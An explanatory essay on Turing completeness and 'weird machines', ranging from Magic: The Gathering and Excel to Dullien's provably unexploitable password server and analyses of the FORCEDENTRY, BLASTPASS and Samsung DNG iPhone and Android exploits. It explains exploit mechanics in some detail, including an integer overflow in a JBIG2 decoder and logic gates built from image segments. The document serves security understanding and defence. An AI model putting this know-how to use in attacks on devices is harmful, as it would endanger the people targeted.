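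Each tape cell is a creature token, whose type represents the symbol in that cell. The cards on the table have no fixed order, so the token's size represents the cell's distance from the machine's head. Size consists of two numbers, power and toughness, which are equal here. The token under the head is 2/2, its neighbours are 3/3, the next ones 4/4 and so on. Green tokens represent cells to the left of the head, and white tokens represent cells to the right.

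Suppose the head is on an Aetherborn, the creature type that stands for the first symbol. The first player, Alice, must cast a spell that shrinks every creature by 2 for the turn, which kills only the token under the head. The death triggers a card that reads "Whenever an Aetherborn dies, create a 2/2 white Sliver". (The constructors got this text by using Magic cards that change the wording of other cards.) The Sliver is the new symbol, and its colour determines which way the head moves. Alice's next spell enlarges all creatures of that colour by 2, and a later one shrinks every creature by 1.

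| Stage | Left neighbour | Cell just read | Right neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the step | Green 3/3 | 2/2 Aetherborn | White 3/3 |
| After reading and writing | Green 3/3 | White 2/2 Sliver | White 3/3 |
| After white creatures gain 2 | Green 3/3 | White 4/4 Sliver | White 5/5 |
| After all creatures lose 1 | Green 2/2 | White 3/3 Sliver | White 4/4 |

The left neighbour is now 2/2, so the head has moved one cell to the left.

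The machine has 36 rules, 18 for each state, and each rule has its own card. One state's cards are active while the other's are temporarily out of the game, and the two sets swap every turn. A step normally takes four turns for each player, so the same set is active again afterward. If the state changes, the step takes only three turns, which leaves the other set active. Special tokens mark the ends of the tape. When the head reaches one, the game creates a blank cell there and a new marker one place further out, so the tape never runs out.

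If the machine halts, Alice receives a blue creature, the last colour she needs for a card that wins the game. If it runs forever, the game is a draw. So no procedure can determine the result of every such game, even though neither player has any decisions left. A 2012 design used cards with effects that a player "may" apply, so a player could stop the computation by declining. Churchill and colleagues replaced these with compulsory effects. They also give a tournament-legal 60-card deck that can set up the position on the first turn, given the right draw. *Riftbound is Turing Complete* (2026) makes the same claim for another card game.

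A year later, Biderman (2020) added player decisions in *Magic* before the machine starts. In each of n rounds, Alice or her opponent Bob chooses a whole number of any size, which goes on the machine's tape. Alice tries to make the machine halt, and Bob tries to keep it running. She can force a win only if a statement of the form "there is an x such that for every y there is a z ..." is true. Deciding whether a player can force a win in n moves is therefore at least as hard as deciding whether arithmetic statements with n such alternations are true. When n has no limit, no single formula of arithmetic can describe all the winning positions.

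Most of these problems would remain unsolvable even with a device that solves the halting problem. The game only simulates a Turing machine, and the additional difficulty comes from choosing a strategy when there are infinitely many options. Biderman also counts a game as won in n moves if every move after the nth is forced, although the machine may then run for any length of time.

### Formulas, slides and pixels

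A spreadsheet can run Rule 110 without any macros. If the first row holds 0s and 1s, this formula in cell B2 calculates the next value of cell B1:

```
=IF(C1=1, IF(A1+B1=2, 0, 1), B1)
```

The formula computes one step when it is copied across the second row, and each further row computes another. The program recalculates the sheet automatically, so nobody needs to click. But the calculation ends at the last row that contains the formula, and an Excel sheet has at most 1,048,576 rows and 16,384 columns. Excel also normally doesn't allow formulas that depend on their own result, so no cell can act as a loop, and the number of steps is fixed before the calculation starts.

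LAMBDA, which Microsoft first offered to Excel's test users in December 2020, removes this limit from the formula language. It lets users define and name their own functions, and a function may call itself:

```
STEPS = LAMBDA(n, IF(n=1, 0, 1 + STEPS(IF(ISEVEN(n), n/2, 3*n+1))))
```

This function repeatedly halves a number if it is even, or triples it and adds 1 if it is odd, and counts the steps until it reaches 1. It takes 10 steps from 26 but 111 from 27. The size of the formula or the sheet doesn't determine the number of steps. (Cook cites a tag system that does the same calculation with only three rules.) Functions that can call themselves and build ever larger values can compute anything a Turing machine can. This is true of Excel's formula language but not of the program itself, which limits how deeply calls can nest and how much text a cell can hold.

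*Surprisingly Turing-Complete* lists two cases that are harder to classify. In 2017 Tom Wildenhain built a Turing machine from PowerPoint animations, without macros. The user has to keep clicking the only active element, as on the first CSS pages, and the tape is limited to the length drawn on the slides. A JPEG XL image can describe each pixel in terms of its neighbours, which is enough to encode Rule 110 in 50 bytes. The decoder needs no clicks, but the format apparently divides images into squares of at most 1,024 pixels on each side to allow parallel decoding. A square can then hold about 1,024 steps of a row of 1,024 cells.

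### Six questions to ask of a claim

These cases suggest six questions for anyone who reads that a format is Turing-complete.

1. Can the memory grow without limit while the rules stay the same?
2. Can the computation take any number of steps?
3. What drives each step? A user who repeats fixed actions adds no computing power, but one who has to look at the result and choose does part of the work.
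4. How much of the computing happens when someone prepares the input?
5. Is there a fixed sign that the computation has halted?
6. Does the claim concern the specification or a particular program?

The fourth question is the hardest to settle. In an extreme case, another computer could run the program and send only the answer, and a format that can display a single digit would seem to have computed it. Specialists disagree about how much outside computation to allow, as a dispute over a very small Turing machine showed.

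In 2002 Wolfram published a universal machine with two states and five symbols. It simulates Rule 110 and needs the same repeating background. *Book Review*, a review of Wolfram's book, objected that users had to encode their programs for it "in an extremely complicated way". In May 2007 Wolfram offered $25,000 for a proof that a smaller machine, with two states and three symbols, is or is not universal. Alex Smith, a 20-year-old undergraduate in Birmingham, won the prize that October with a 40-page proof.

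Smith first showed that the machine can simulate any cyclic tag system for any chosen number of steps, with that number encoded on the tape. To simulate an unlimited run, he then placed the starting conditions for longer and longer runs one after another on an infinite tape. The tape's contents never settle into a repeating pattern, so something has to calculate them. Wolfram writes in *The Prize Is Won; The Simplest Universal Turing Machine Is Proved* that an earlier draft in effect needed another universal computer to prepare the tape for each program. Smith's final version used a much simpler procedure.

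The Stanford computer scientist Vaughan Pratt argued that the proof contained an elementary fallacy. Two systems that are not universal on their own may be universal together, so the simplicity of the preparation did not prove that the machine was universal. By the same reasoning, Pratt wrote, a linear bounded automaton, whose tape is only as long as its input, would be universal, because a simple program could add enough symbols to the input to give the automaton room to simulate any machine. Smith (2007), in *Simple Turing machines, Universality, Encodings, etc*, replied that no simple program could calculate how many symbols to add, because a universal machine can run a search even when there is no way to tell in advance when, or whether, it will succeed. Smith added that the prize's definition allowed an infinite starting tape as long as the method of preparing it was obviously not universal.

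Pratt's objection in *2,3 Turing machine proof controversy* (2007) is narrower. A repeating background did not trouble Pratt much, because a Turing machine with a few more states could write one itself. A background that never repeats seemed more doubtful, since it resembled restarting the machine repeatedly with new instructions. In the same exchange, the computer scientist Bob Hearn defended Rule 110's background, arguing that all cells of a cellular automaton compute at once, so it makes sense to give each a starting value.

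Universality proved difficult to define. Pratt proposed a definition, found that it admitted Smith's machine, and then decided that the definition was flawed. The logician Alasdair Urquhart, in *Smallest universal machine*, called the notion of universality in the proof unclear. Martin Davis, a member of the prize committee, wrote that as far as he knew no member had approved the proof. The proof eventually appeared in 2020 in a journal that Wolfram had founded. Calude (2011) lists the machine, alongside the five-symbol machine, among those with a weak form of universality. This seems the fairest description, since it covers what Smith's machine can do without treating its infinite tape as an ordinary input.

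The table applies the six questions to the main cases.

| Case | Unlimited memory? | Unlimited steps? | What drives the steps? | Does preparing the input do the computing? | Sign of halting | What the claim concerns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 110 | Yes, an infinite row | Yes | The rule itself | No, but the background must repeat forever | A set bit sequence | A mathematical system |
| First CSS grid | No, each width needs new rules | Yes, if the page grows | A user's fixed key presses | No | A bit sequence, if the grid is wide enough | One demonstration |
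| Repaired CSS grid | Yes, if the page grows | Yes, if the page grows | A user's fixed clicks and key presses | No, but the page must supply the background | A bit sequence | The specification |
| CSS Turing machine | No, a fixed tape | Yes | The page, once the pointer is in place | No | The tape stops changing | One demonstration |
| x86CSS | No, 1.5 kB by default | Yes, while the page is open | A CSS animation | No, only ordinary compiling | The program can display a message | Chromium browsers |
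| Magic | Yes, new tokens | Yes | Players making forced moves | No | Alice wins | The game's rules |
| Copied formulas | No | No, one per row | Automatic recalculation | No | A bit sequence, if it appears in time | Spreadsheets in general |
| LAMBDA | Yes, in the language | Yes, in the language | Automatic recalculation | No | The function returns a value | The formula language, not Excel's limits |
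| PowerPoint | No, a fixed tape | Yes, while the user clicks | A user's clicks | No | Visible on the slide | One demonstration |
| JPEG XL | No, 1,024 cells | No, about 1,024 | The decoder | No | A bit sequence, if it appears in time | The format |
| Wolfram's 2-state, 3-symbol machine | Yes, an infinite tape | Yes | The machine itself | Disputed | None built in, as the machine never halts | A mathematical system |

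Magic: The Gathering has the strongest claim to Turing completeness, though it is among the least useful examples to an attacker. The game starts from a finite position, creates its own tape and ends visibly when the machine halts.

### Why finite machines still matter

In principle, a checker could follow any finite machine until a state repeats, but the 1.5 kB of memory in x86CSS can be in 2<sup>12,288</sup> different states, far too many to go through. A limit on a computation helps only if the checker can feasibly run the computation up to that limit. This is feasible for a square of a JPEG XL image, which has about a million pixels. But an emulated processor may run as long as the page stays open, so the checker can only run it for a while and then stop without an answer.

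Attackers seldom need unlimited memory either. They can use their own machines to compute beforehand anything that depends only on information they already have. Computing inside the target is useful when the next step depends on something only the target holds, such as the randomly chosen address of a library in its memory. A small machine that can read, add and compare is enough to find the address and adjust the rest of the attack. *Surprisingly Turing-Complete* mentions a real attack on dissidents that combined a memory bug with a machine built from the operations of the image format JBIG2.

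Without such a bug, the machine can do only what its format allows. x86CSS can write characters on its own page, read which buttons a visitor presses, and use up processor time. Emulating a processor does not let it open the visitor's files. Conversely, even a very simple stylesheet can make the browser load an image from a server its author chooses, and that request reveals that someone has opened the page.

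## A password server whose exploitability can be proved

Computing power is a poor measure of danger, as the stylesheets show, and a better measure has to start from what an attacker gains. Dullien's *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability*, a 2017 preprint published in a journal in 2020, builds such a measure around a very small server that stores passwords and secrets. Dullien wrote two versions of the server and considered an attacker who can flip a single bit of its memory. The flip exposes the secret in one version, but Dullien proves that it is practically useless against the other.

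### The intended machine and its emulator

Each input to the server is a pair of 32-bit numbers, a password and a secret. If the password is new, the server stores the pair. If the password is already in memory, the server outputs the secret stored with it and deletes that pair. The server outputs 0 as an error message if either number is 0, or if the password is new and the server already holds 5,000 pairs. Few input formats are more restricted, and a recognizer for this one would have almost nothing to reject.

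This description defines what Dullien calls the intended finite-state machine. It has one state for every possible set of stored pairs, and each input determines the next state. The intended machine has no bugs by definition, but it exists only as an idea. The programmer writes a program that makes a general-purpose computer imitate the intended machine. Dullien therefore treats all software as an emulator, and a bug as a departure from the machine that the software should emulate.

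The computer has far more possible states than the intended machine, and they fall into three groups:

- A **sane state** represents some state of the intended machine. Many sane states can represent the same one, because the order of the pairs in memory makes no difference to it.
- A **transitory state** occurs partway through a normal step, for example when the server has written a new password but not yet the secret. It always leads to the intended next state, whatever the attacker does.
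- A **weird state** is any other state.

Weird states usually come from programming errors, but faulty hardware can cause them too. In some memory chips, repeatedly reading the same rows flips bits in neighbouring rows. Dullien and Mark Seaborn used this effect, called Rowhammer, to take control of an operating system kernel in 2015.

A program usually cannot detect that it has entered a weird state, so it keeps applying steps its author wrote for sane states. Formally, the weird machine is the device that results when the emulated steps of the intended machine operate on weird states. It stops when the computer returns to a sane or transitory state.

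Dullien defines exploitation as steering the program into a suitable sane state, moving it from there into a weird state, and then programming the weird machine to violate a security property. A security property is a part of the specification that makes a statement about the intended machine's states, inputs and outputs. Strange behaviour that violates no such property is a malfunction but not an exploit.

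### The guessing game

The server's security property is that nobody can do better than guess. Dullien states it as a game, as cryptographers do, and takes the idea of two duelling machines from Vanegue (2014), in *The Weird Machines in Proof-Carrying Code*, which concerns programs that come with proofs of their own safety. The attacker first chooses an attacking program, or a random mixture of several. This program exchanges messages with the server for as long as the attacker likes. The defender then stores a password and a secret, both drawn at random, and the attacking program continues. If it sends n inputs in total, the property requires:

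P(the server outputs the defender's secret) ≤ n / 2<sup>32</sup>

Each input is worth at most one guess among 2<sup>32</sup> values, so a thousand inputs give a chance of about one in four million.

To model memory corruption, Dullien lets the attacker pause the server at any point after the defender's turn, flip any one bit of memory outside the seven cells that serve as registers, and let the server continue. Real attackers can rarely choose so precisely, but Dullien deliberately made this one stronger because a program that resists it also resists weaker attackers.

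### One flipped bit in a linked list

The more efficient version of the server keeps each pair in a triple of neighbouring cells, which hold the password, the secret and a link, the address of another triple. One chain of links connects the triples in use, and the server follows it to look up a password. A second chain connects the free triples. To delete a pair, the server puts its triple at the front of the free chain by writing the address of the previous front triple into the link cell.

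In Dullien's attack, the attacker stores three pairs, and the defender's pair goes into the next triple. The attacker then retrieves two pairs and stores two new ones in their place. All this is normal use, and the server is still in a sane state. One of the attacker's new triples is now in cells 6 to 8, directly before the defender's, and the link in the other new triple points to it with the address 6. The attacker flips the last bit of that link, which changes the 6 to a 7.

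| Cell | Contents | Role before the flip | Role after the flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Number chosen by the attacker | Password | None |
| 7 | Number chosen by the attacker | Secret | Password |
| 8 | An address | Link | Secret |
| 9 | Defender's password | Password | Password and link |
| 10 | Defender's secret | Secret | Secret |

The server now reads cells 7 to 9 as a triple. When the attacker sends the number in cell 7 as a password, the server finds a match, outputs cell 8 and deletes the supposed pair by writing 12, the address of the first free triple, into cell 9. Cell 9 is still the password cell of the defender's triple, so the defender's password is now 12. The attacker sends 12 and receives the secret.

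(Dullien's diagrams assume that new triples join the end of the chain. The printed code adds them at the front, where flipping the link in the defender's own triple has the same effect.)

Nine inputs should give the attacker a chance of success of about one in 477 million, but the attack almost always succeeds. All nine are valid pairs of numbers, so a checker that looked only at their form would accept them. Control-flow integrity, which stops a program from jumping to places its code does not allow, would not help either, because the server runs only its own instructions, in an order that its code permits.

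### Why a flat array resists

The slower version has 5,000 slots of two cells each, with no links between them, and searches them from the beginning. A slot counts as empty if its password is 0, and a new pair goes into the first empty slot. While it runs, the server uses only addresses stored in the protected registers.

Dullien aims to prove that an ordinary attacker, who cannot flip a bit, can obtain all the same outputs as one who can, with at most 10,000 extra inputs. Suppose the flip changes one bit of a stored password. If the attacker knew the old password, an ordinary attacker could retrieve the pair and store it again under the changed password. The pair has to return to its old slot, so the ordinary attacker first fills any earlier empty slots with dummy pairs and removes them afterwards. This takes up to 4,999 inputs to fill the slots, 4,999 to empty them and two for the pair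 itself. If the attacker did not know the old password, the changed one is just as hard to guess.

A flip in a stored secret works in much the same way, and a flip that turns a password into 0 deletes the pair. These changes all lead to sane states. A flip can also produce a weird state, either by giving two pairs the same password or by turning a secret into 0. With a duplicate password, the server outputs one secret at the first request and the other at the second. An ordinary attacker can get the same outputs by storing the two pairs under different passwords and requesting them in the same order. A secret of 0 makes the server output 0, which anyone can obtain by sending an invalid input. The flat array therefore has a weird machine too, but none of its programs reveals the defender's secret.

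In the talk slides *Understanding the fundamentals of attacks*, Dullien (2016) distinguishes this result from a proof of correctness. A provably correct program cannot enter a weird state through software alone. A non-exploitable program may enter weird states, but it returns harmlessly to a sane state from every one that a given attacker can reach. A flawless linked-list server would be correct in this sense, but a single hardware fault could still break it.

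### Gaps in the proof

The proof rests on two lemmas, one describing the possible transitory states and the other listing what a flip can do. Dullien does not prove them, saying that a reader can "easily" verify them by inspecting the code, but they miss a case. According to the text, the server zeroes both cells of a slot when it deletes a pair, but the printed code zeroes only the password, so the old secret stays in a slot that counts as empty. Flipping one bit of the zeroed password can change it to 1, and anyone who then sends 1 receives the old secret.

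This does no harm within the game, since the server has already output every secret it has deleted. But in ordinary use, if the defender had retrieved the secret in private, an attacker could restore access to it with one bit flip and read it. Adding an instruction to zero the secret as well would prevent this. In the slides, Dullien considers flips in empty slots but assumes that both cells are 0.

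This attack also falls outside Dullien's definition of exploitation, because the server is in a sane state both before and after the flip. *Weird Machines as Insecure Compilation* (Paykin, Mertens and colleagues, 2019) identifies this gap in general terms and proposes a different definition, which compares a program in a high-level language with its compiled version. An attack on the compiled version is an exploit if no surrounding code in the high-level language could have produced the same behaviour. The weird machine is the set of behaviours that exploits can produce.

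One example from Paykin and colleagues uses a language that has natural numbers but no negative ones. The compiler represents them as ordinary integers, so an attacker can pass in −1 and make the program print it. Adding a check that prints nothing for negative numbers still leaves an exploit, because the original program always prints something. They can show that no exploit remains if the check prints 0 instead. Their definition of an exploit depends on what the high-level language protects. They concede that tricking a C program into printing a fixed password from its memory may not count as an exploit, since other C code could have printed the same word.

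Dullien's proof has another problem in its last inequality, which is meant to show that a flip cannot double the attacker's chance from n/2<sup>32</sup> to 2n/2<sup>32</sup>. If it could, an ordinary attacker who imitated the attack would have a chance above 2n/2<sup>32</sup> with n + 10,000 inputs. The guessing bound for that many inputs is (n + 10,000)/2<sup>32</sup>, so the two conflict only if 2n is at least n + 10,000, that is, if n is at least 10,000. Dullien gets a contradiction for every n only by also adding 10,000 to the n in the attacker's assumed chance of success, which nothing justifies.

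For shorter attacks, the imitation argument supports a weaker bound:

P(the server outputs the defender's secret) ≤ (n + 10,000) / 2<sup>32</sup>

The flip thus adds at most 10,000/2<sup>32</sup>, or about one in 430,000, to the attacker's chance of success. For an attack with nine inputs, this bound is about 1,100 times the chance of guessing, so the preprint's claim that the attacker gains less than "a single bit" does not follow. The real gain is probably much smaller than the bound, because nearly all the extra inputs only move dummy pairs in and out. Even this bound is far below the near-certain success of the attack on the linked list.

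The protection of the registers matters more. Once the server has matched one of the attacker's own passwords, a register holds the address of that password and its secret. Flipping one bit of the register can change this to the address of the defender's pair, and the server then outputs the defender's secret. The flat array would fail against an attacker who could flip any single bit, including one in a register. The proof also does not cover two flips, or a bug that overwrites whole cells. Dullien's toy computer keeps its program separate from its data and runs nothing else, whereas a real server's memory also contains libraries with many linked structures.

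Dullien suspects that stored addresses are the main difficulty, because a cell that refers to another cell is hard to keep in a valid state. The flat array avoids stored addresses but is slower, because it must check all 5,000 slots before it can store a new pair. Dullien leaves open which other data structures could resist corruption and how much slower they would be.

### Why Turing completeness is the wrong measure

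Security researchers often demonstrate an attack technique's power by proving that it is Turing-complete. Dullien calls this "a misuse of the term" in his slides and gives a counterexample. A two-counter machine stores two whole numbers and can only add 1, subtract 1 and test for 0, yet it is Turing-complete if the numbers can grow without limit. A programmer could build one on purpose and let strangers run any program on it without violating any security property. Conversely, the attack on the linked list consists of two inputs after the flip, with no loops or conditions.

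Dullien would measure an attack by the security properties it can violate. The most powerful attack can put the computer into any state and so violate every property. Turing-complete computation on arbitrary memory can do this, but only because it has access to that memory. In the terms used earlier, Dullien's measure is closer to authority than to expressiveness.

Expressiveness still makes an attacker's work easier. Paykin and colleagues argue that attackers want to program their attacks easily and efficiently. Following a proposal by Bratus and Anna Shubina, they ask whether an attack can be composed of smaller, simpler ones. FORCEDENTRY, the attack on dissidents, was composed in this way, building a small computer out of JBIG2 image operations. Attackers who return to the same target can also reuse their pieces. Dullien therefore expects little from defences that block one technique,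 since an attacker may need to get around them only once. Dullien prefers defences that detect corrupted memory and stop the program, whatever the attacker meant to do with the corruption.

### The search in real programs

Nobody has written down the intended machine for a web browser, so Dullien's method is hard to apply to one. *The Good, the Bad, and the Weird*, a 2018 blog post by the security company Trail of Bits, proposed searching instead for pieces of code that accept more than they should. Its example is a short function that attaches a new item after an existing list item if nothing follows it yet. The programmer expects the function to receive list items, but the compiled code accepts almost any address. An attacker who controls the address can use the function to write to memory that holds 0 and read memory that holds anything else. The post suggested describing what must be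 true before each piece of code runs and what will be true afterwards, then tightening the requirements. According to the post, tools to find such pieces automatically did not yet exist.

DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, took up the problem in its HARDEN programme. DARPA's *Hardening Development Toolchains Against Emergent Execution Engines* describes weird machines as robust and portable, even between products that different vendors developed independently. The agency selected eight teams for the four-year programme in October 2022, ExecutiveBiz reported. One contractor, Narf Industries, and its partners received $6.3 million to develop formal models that flag emergent behaviour, according to Locasto in *Narf Investigates New Methods of Detecting Emergent Behavior*.

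The most concrete results for real programs concern a narrower property. In *Sound Abstract Nonexploitability Analysis*, Parolini and Miné (2023) call a program non-exploitable if changing the user's input alone can never change whether a runtime error occurs. A program that divides by a number the user enters is therefore exploitable, but one that divides by a random number is not. Their tool works out which values a user can influence and where errors might occur. It is sound for the subset of C that it handles, though it may raise false alarms. They ran it on 77 standard command-line programs of up to 4,188 lines. The tool proved that users cannot trigger 3,498 (74%) of the 4,715 possible errors that the analyser had reported.

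Parolini and Miné examine whether an attacker can cause an error, whereas Dullien assumes an error has occurred and examines what the attacker can do next. Their definition therefore misses cases where Dullien's theory is strongest. A program that always copies 100 bytes of user input into a space for 10 has the same error whatever the user enters, so it is non-exploitable under their definition, even though the user chooses the bytes that overwrite memory.

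Proof of exploitability is also rare in the wider field. *Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities* (2026) surveyed 246 tools that look for security flaws in source code. Only 11.8% of the papers claimed to have found exploitable flaws.

Other researchers have begun to relax Dullien's limits. *Efficient Symbolic Execution of Software under Fault Attacks* (2025) replaces the single flip with a "fault budget", the largest number of hardware faults an attacker can cause in one run, and checks whether those faults can make a program violate a stated property. *Weird Machine Compositors* (2026) describes software platforms on which two processing stages, each correct on its own, form a weird machine when one feeds the other. Analysing each stage separately would miss this weird machine.

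## PDF images and fonts as programs

Dullien's password server is small enough for a proof, but a PDF reader is far larger because a PDF file can contain other formats. One page can hold text, fonts, photographs and scans, each with its own decoder. Some parts of PDF are programming languages by design, while others only describe pictures or letters. In 2021, attackers built a working computer out of one of the picture formats, the one used for black-and-white scans.

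### What PDF allows by design

PDF descends from PostScript, a full programming language for printers. Its designers left out the loops and variables but kept a small piece of PostScript for "calculator functions", which convert colours and shape the dots that printers use to imitate grey. This one doubles a brightness value and limits the result to 1:

```
{ dup 0.5 gt { pop 1 } { 2 mul } ifelse }
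```

The input starts on a stack. The function copies it and tests whether the copy is greater than 0.5. If so, the function replaces the input with 1. Otherwise, it multiplies the input by 2.

Adobe's PDF reference, in a copy hosted by VeryPDF, limits these functions to numbers and true-or-false values, without strings, arrays, procedures, variables or names. The bilingual copy of the standard's operator list, *附录 B(规范性)Type 4 函数中的操作符*, contains only two conditional operators, "if" and "ifelse", and no loops. According to a comment in *zfunc4.c*, part of the open-source PDF interpreter Ghostscript, a block of code may appear only directly before one of those two operators. A function therefore cannot store a block and run it again. Each operator runs at most once per evaluation, so the length of the function limits its running time. Memory is also limited. Artifex Software's *gsfunc4.c*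 reserves a stack of 256 values, although according to the file the PDF specification requires only 100. A checker can establish the limits on time and memory without running the function.

PDF also allows JavaScript, which can be used to check forms, for example. In January 2025 a programmer known as ading2210 used it to run the game Doom inside a PDF in the Chrome browser. However, PDF readers don't have to support JavaScript. Beer and Groß, of Google's security research team Project Zero, recall that scripts made PDF a popular target around 2011, because a script can calculate whatever an exploit needs. Apple's PDF code, part of the CoreGraphics library, does not seem to run JavaScript, so the attackers of 2021 had to do their calculations another way.

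### Logic gates in a scan decoder

Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, captured the attack, known as FORCEDENTRY, on a Saudi activist's iPhone. It came from NSO Group, an Israeli company that sells hacking tools to governments, and it worked without the victim opening or clicking anything. Apple fixed the flaw in September 2021, and Beer and Groß published their analysis that December.

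The attack arrived as an iMessage attachment whose name ended in ".gif". Apple wanted GIF animations to repeat endlessly, so the phone made an altered copy of each one before it displayed the message. The library that made the copy ignored the file's name and guessed the format from the contents. As a result, anyone who knew a person's phone number could send files to more than 20 image decoders on their phone. The supposed GIF was a PDF containing JBIG2 images.

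JBIG2 dates from the late 1990s and compresses scans of text. A scanned page repeats the same letters, so a JBIG2 encoder can store one picture of an "e" and a list of the places where it belongs. Because the copies differ slightly from the original letters, the encoder can XOR each original with the stored picture, which gives a mask with a 1 at every wrong pixel. The decoder then XORs the mask with the stored picture to recover the original letter. This process, called refinement, can take several steps. Each step combines bitmaps with AND, OR, XOR or XNOR (the opposite of XOR), and can use pixels already on the page.

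A JBIG2 image is a series of commands, called segments, which the decoder carries out in order. If the bitmaps shrink to a single pixel, each refinement step becomes a logic gate, with black and white standing for 1 and 0. XOR with 1 reverses a bit, so an AND followed by XOR with 1 makes a NAND gate:

| a | b | a AND b | (a AND b) XOR 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
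| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Engineers can build every other logic gate from NAND gates, and so any digital circuit. JBIG2's own operators make some circuits shorter. To add two binary numbers, a circuit needs two formulas for each position:

```
sum       = a XOR b XOR carry_in
carry_out = (a AND b) OR (carry_in AND (a XOR b))
```

The two formulas take five operations in total, because both can use the same a XOR b. Adding two 64-bit numbers one bit at a time therefore takes about 320 operations, plus some copying. A comparator is simpler. XNOR yields 1 wherever two bits agree, and an AND over all 64 results yields 1 only if the numbers are equal.

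A circuit has no jumps, but it can select one of two values. If c is the result of a comparison, the formula (c AND x) OR ((NOT c) AND y) gives x when c is 1 and y when c is 0. The circuit computes both values and keeps one, much as programs made only of mov instructions do. The FORCEDENTRY file used more than 70,000 segments to define a small computer with registers, a 64-bit adder and a comparator.

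### How a counting error removed the edges of the page

On its own, this computer could only have drawn pixels. The attack also used a memory error in the JBIG2 decoder, which Apple had taken from the open-source PDF reader Xpdf.

Before drawing text, the decoder counts the letter pictures it will need and reserves memory for a list of them. The count is a 32-bit number, so after about 4.3 billion it starts again from zero. The attackers' file referred to so many pictures that the count wrapped round to a small value, so the decoder reserved too little memory and wrote past the end of it.

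The overflow would have written more than 32 gigabytes and crashed the decoder if it had continued. But the first excess entries overwrote the decoder's own list of segments, and the damaged segments no longer counted as sources of pictures, so the writing soon stopped. By then, the overflow had reached the record that describes the current page and replaced the page's height with a very large number. The decoder uses this height to check that each drawing command stays on the page, so commands could now read and write memory far outside the page.

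The circuit could use these commands to change the page's record and so control where later commands would read and write. In Dullien's terms, the counting error put the decoder into a weird state, and ordinary drawing commands then served as the weird machine's instructions.

### What JBIG2 can compute without the error

Without the memory error, JBIG2 is not Turing complete, although Beer and Groß call it "turing-complete" in a heading and *Surprisingly Turing-Complete* lists it among its examples. The decoder reads the segments once, and no segment can send it back to an earlier one, so the file fixes the number of steps in advance. A file can simulate a Turing machine for a thousand steps, but simulating two thousand takes a longer file, and the program that writes the file has to supply the repetition. Beer and Groß argue that NAND gates can form a circuit for any computable function.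 This is correct for inputs of any one fixed size, but longer inputs need a larger circuit. A checker can find out what an intact JBIG2 image computes by decoding it.

(With the error, a circuit that can write to the decoder's memory might also be able to reset the decoder's position in the file, which would make a loop. FORCEDENTRY did not need one, because everything ran in a single pass.)

An intact JBIG2 image also has no unknown input, so its author could calculate the final picture beforehand. The memory error let the circuit take input from the process's memory. FORCEDENTRY used its adder and comparator to search that memory and calculate the library addresses the exploit needed. It had to do this on the device because the attack was a single message, with no opportunity to send information back and wait for a second file.

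The error also let the attackers write the circuit's results into the process's data, so they could take over the process and use whatever authority it had. Apple had built a strict sandbox, called BlastDoor, to limit what code that handles incoming messages can reach, but the process that copied GIFs ran outside it, in a weaker sandbox. The attackers used the circuit to prepare their escape from that weaker sandbox.

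After the attack, Apple did more than fix the counting error. iOS 15, released on 20 September 2021, moved all GIF decoding into BlastDoor. For phones on the older system, an update on 26 October reduced the number of image formats that the copying process would accept. Beer and Groß cite Apple as the source for both changes. Although neither change makes JBIG2 less expressive, restricting the formats keeps attackers from reaching unneeded decoders, including any with undiscovered bugs, and moving the decoding into BlastDoor gives a successful attacker fewer privileges.

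### Why BLASTPASS needed no machine in the image

In September 2023 Citizen Lab reported another NSO attack, BLASTPASS, on an employee of a civil society organisation based in Washington. It used WebP, an image format Google introduced in 2010. Beer's *An analysis of the NSO BLASTPASS iMessage exploit* (March 2025) describes the expectation that the attack would work like FORCEDENTRY. Lossless WebP can store each pixel as a difference from a prediction based on its neighbours, and has several other reversible transformations. If a memory error let these run outside the image, they might form a computer, as JBIG2's operators had.

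Beer wrote a program to read every part of the image and found no such computer. The compressed image was only 1,052 bytes, nearly all of it tables for decompression. The decoder built its lookup tables before checking whether the descriptions in the file were valid. Invalid descriptions could produce tables larger than the reserved memory, so the decoder wrote a four-byte value past the end. It then detected the mistake and stopped reading the image. The attackers had almost no control over the value, and no later image commands could run.

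The difficult part was in the file's metadata, where a field meant for a camera manufacturer's notes held about 5.5 megabytes of structured data. Reading this data caused nearly half a million memory allocations, which arranged the process's memory so that the single bad write would damage the allocator's records. This damage started a chain of errors that ended with the phone treating data from the file as a genuine object.

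The file also contained correct memory addresses for the particular phone, so the attackers already knew where the phone had loaded its libraries when they built the file. Beer suspects they learned these addresses through a separate attack through HomeKit, Apple's system for household devices, because phones attacked in this way had received a lot of HomeKit traffic. Beer concludes that splitting the attack into two phases, one to learn the addresses and another to run code, removed the need for a new weird machine.

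BLASTPASS still did a lot of computation once it had control. Apple's processors attach a cryptographic signature to addresses of code to stop attackers from substituting their own. The attackers left the signed addresses alone and replaced the unsigned addresses of the tables that contained them, which let them chain together functions already on the phone. Those functions started a program written for NSExpression, an Apple feature that evaluates expressions stored as data. The program intercepted incoming messages and waited for one with the key to decrypt its next stage. FORCEDENTRY had also used NSExpression for its sandbox escape, but it needed the JBIG2 circuit to reach that stage.

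The difference between the two attacks fits Dullien's view that what an attacker gains matters more than how much a technique can compute. The WebP image could compute nothing useful, yet the attack ran code on a fully updated iPhone. A filter that looked only for suspicious computation in images would have missed it, but the decoder could have stopped it by checking the tables before building them.

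The WebP file had a ".png" extension and arrived inside an Apple Wallet pass, which the phone processed for a preview. Apple's restrictions on GIFs did not cover this path. BlastDoor handled the pass, though Beer thinks the encrypted stage probably contained a BlastDoor escape. Beer argues that isolating processes makes attacks longer but does not necessarily reduce how much code a stranger's file can reach. Beer recommends limiting the metadata's size or using a strict parser that rejects duplicate entries, which this attack used heavily.

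### Lens corrections as instructions

Google Project Zero (2025) analysed an attack on Samsung phones that resembles FORCEDENTRY more closely. Between July 2024 and February 2025, someone uploaded six suspicious images to VirusTotal, a service that scans files for malware. They were in DNG, a format for unprocessed photographs. A DNG file can include lists of operations for the decoder to apply, such as correcting lens distortion. The current specification defines 14 kinds, and an ordinary photograph uses a handful of operations. The last list in the file Project Zero examined had 5,347 operations, for an image of 16 by 16 pixels.

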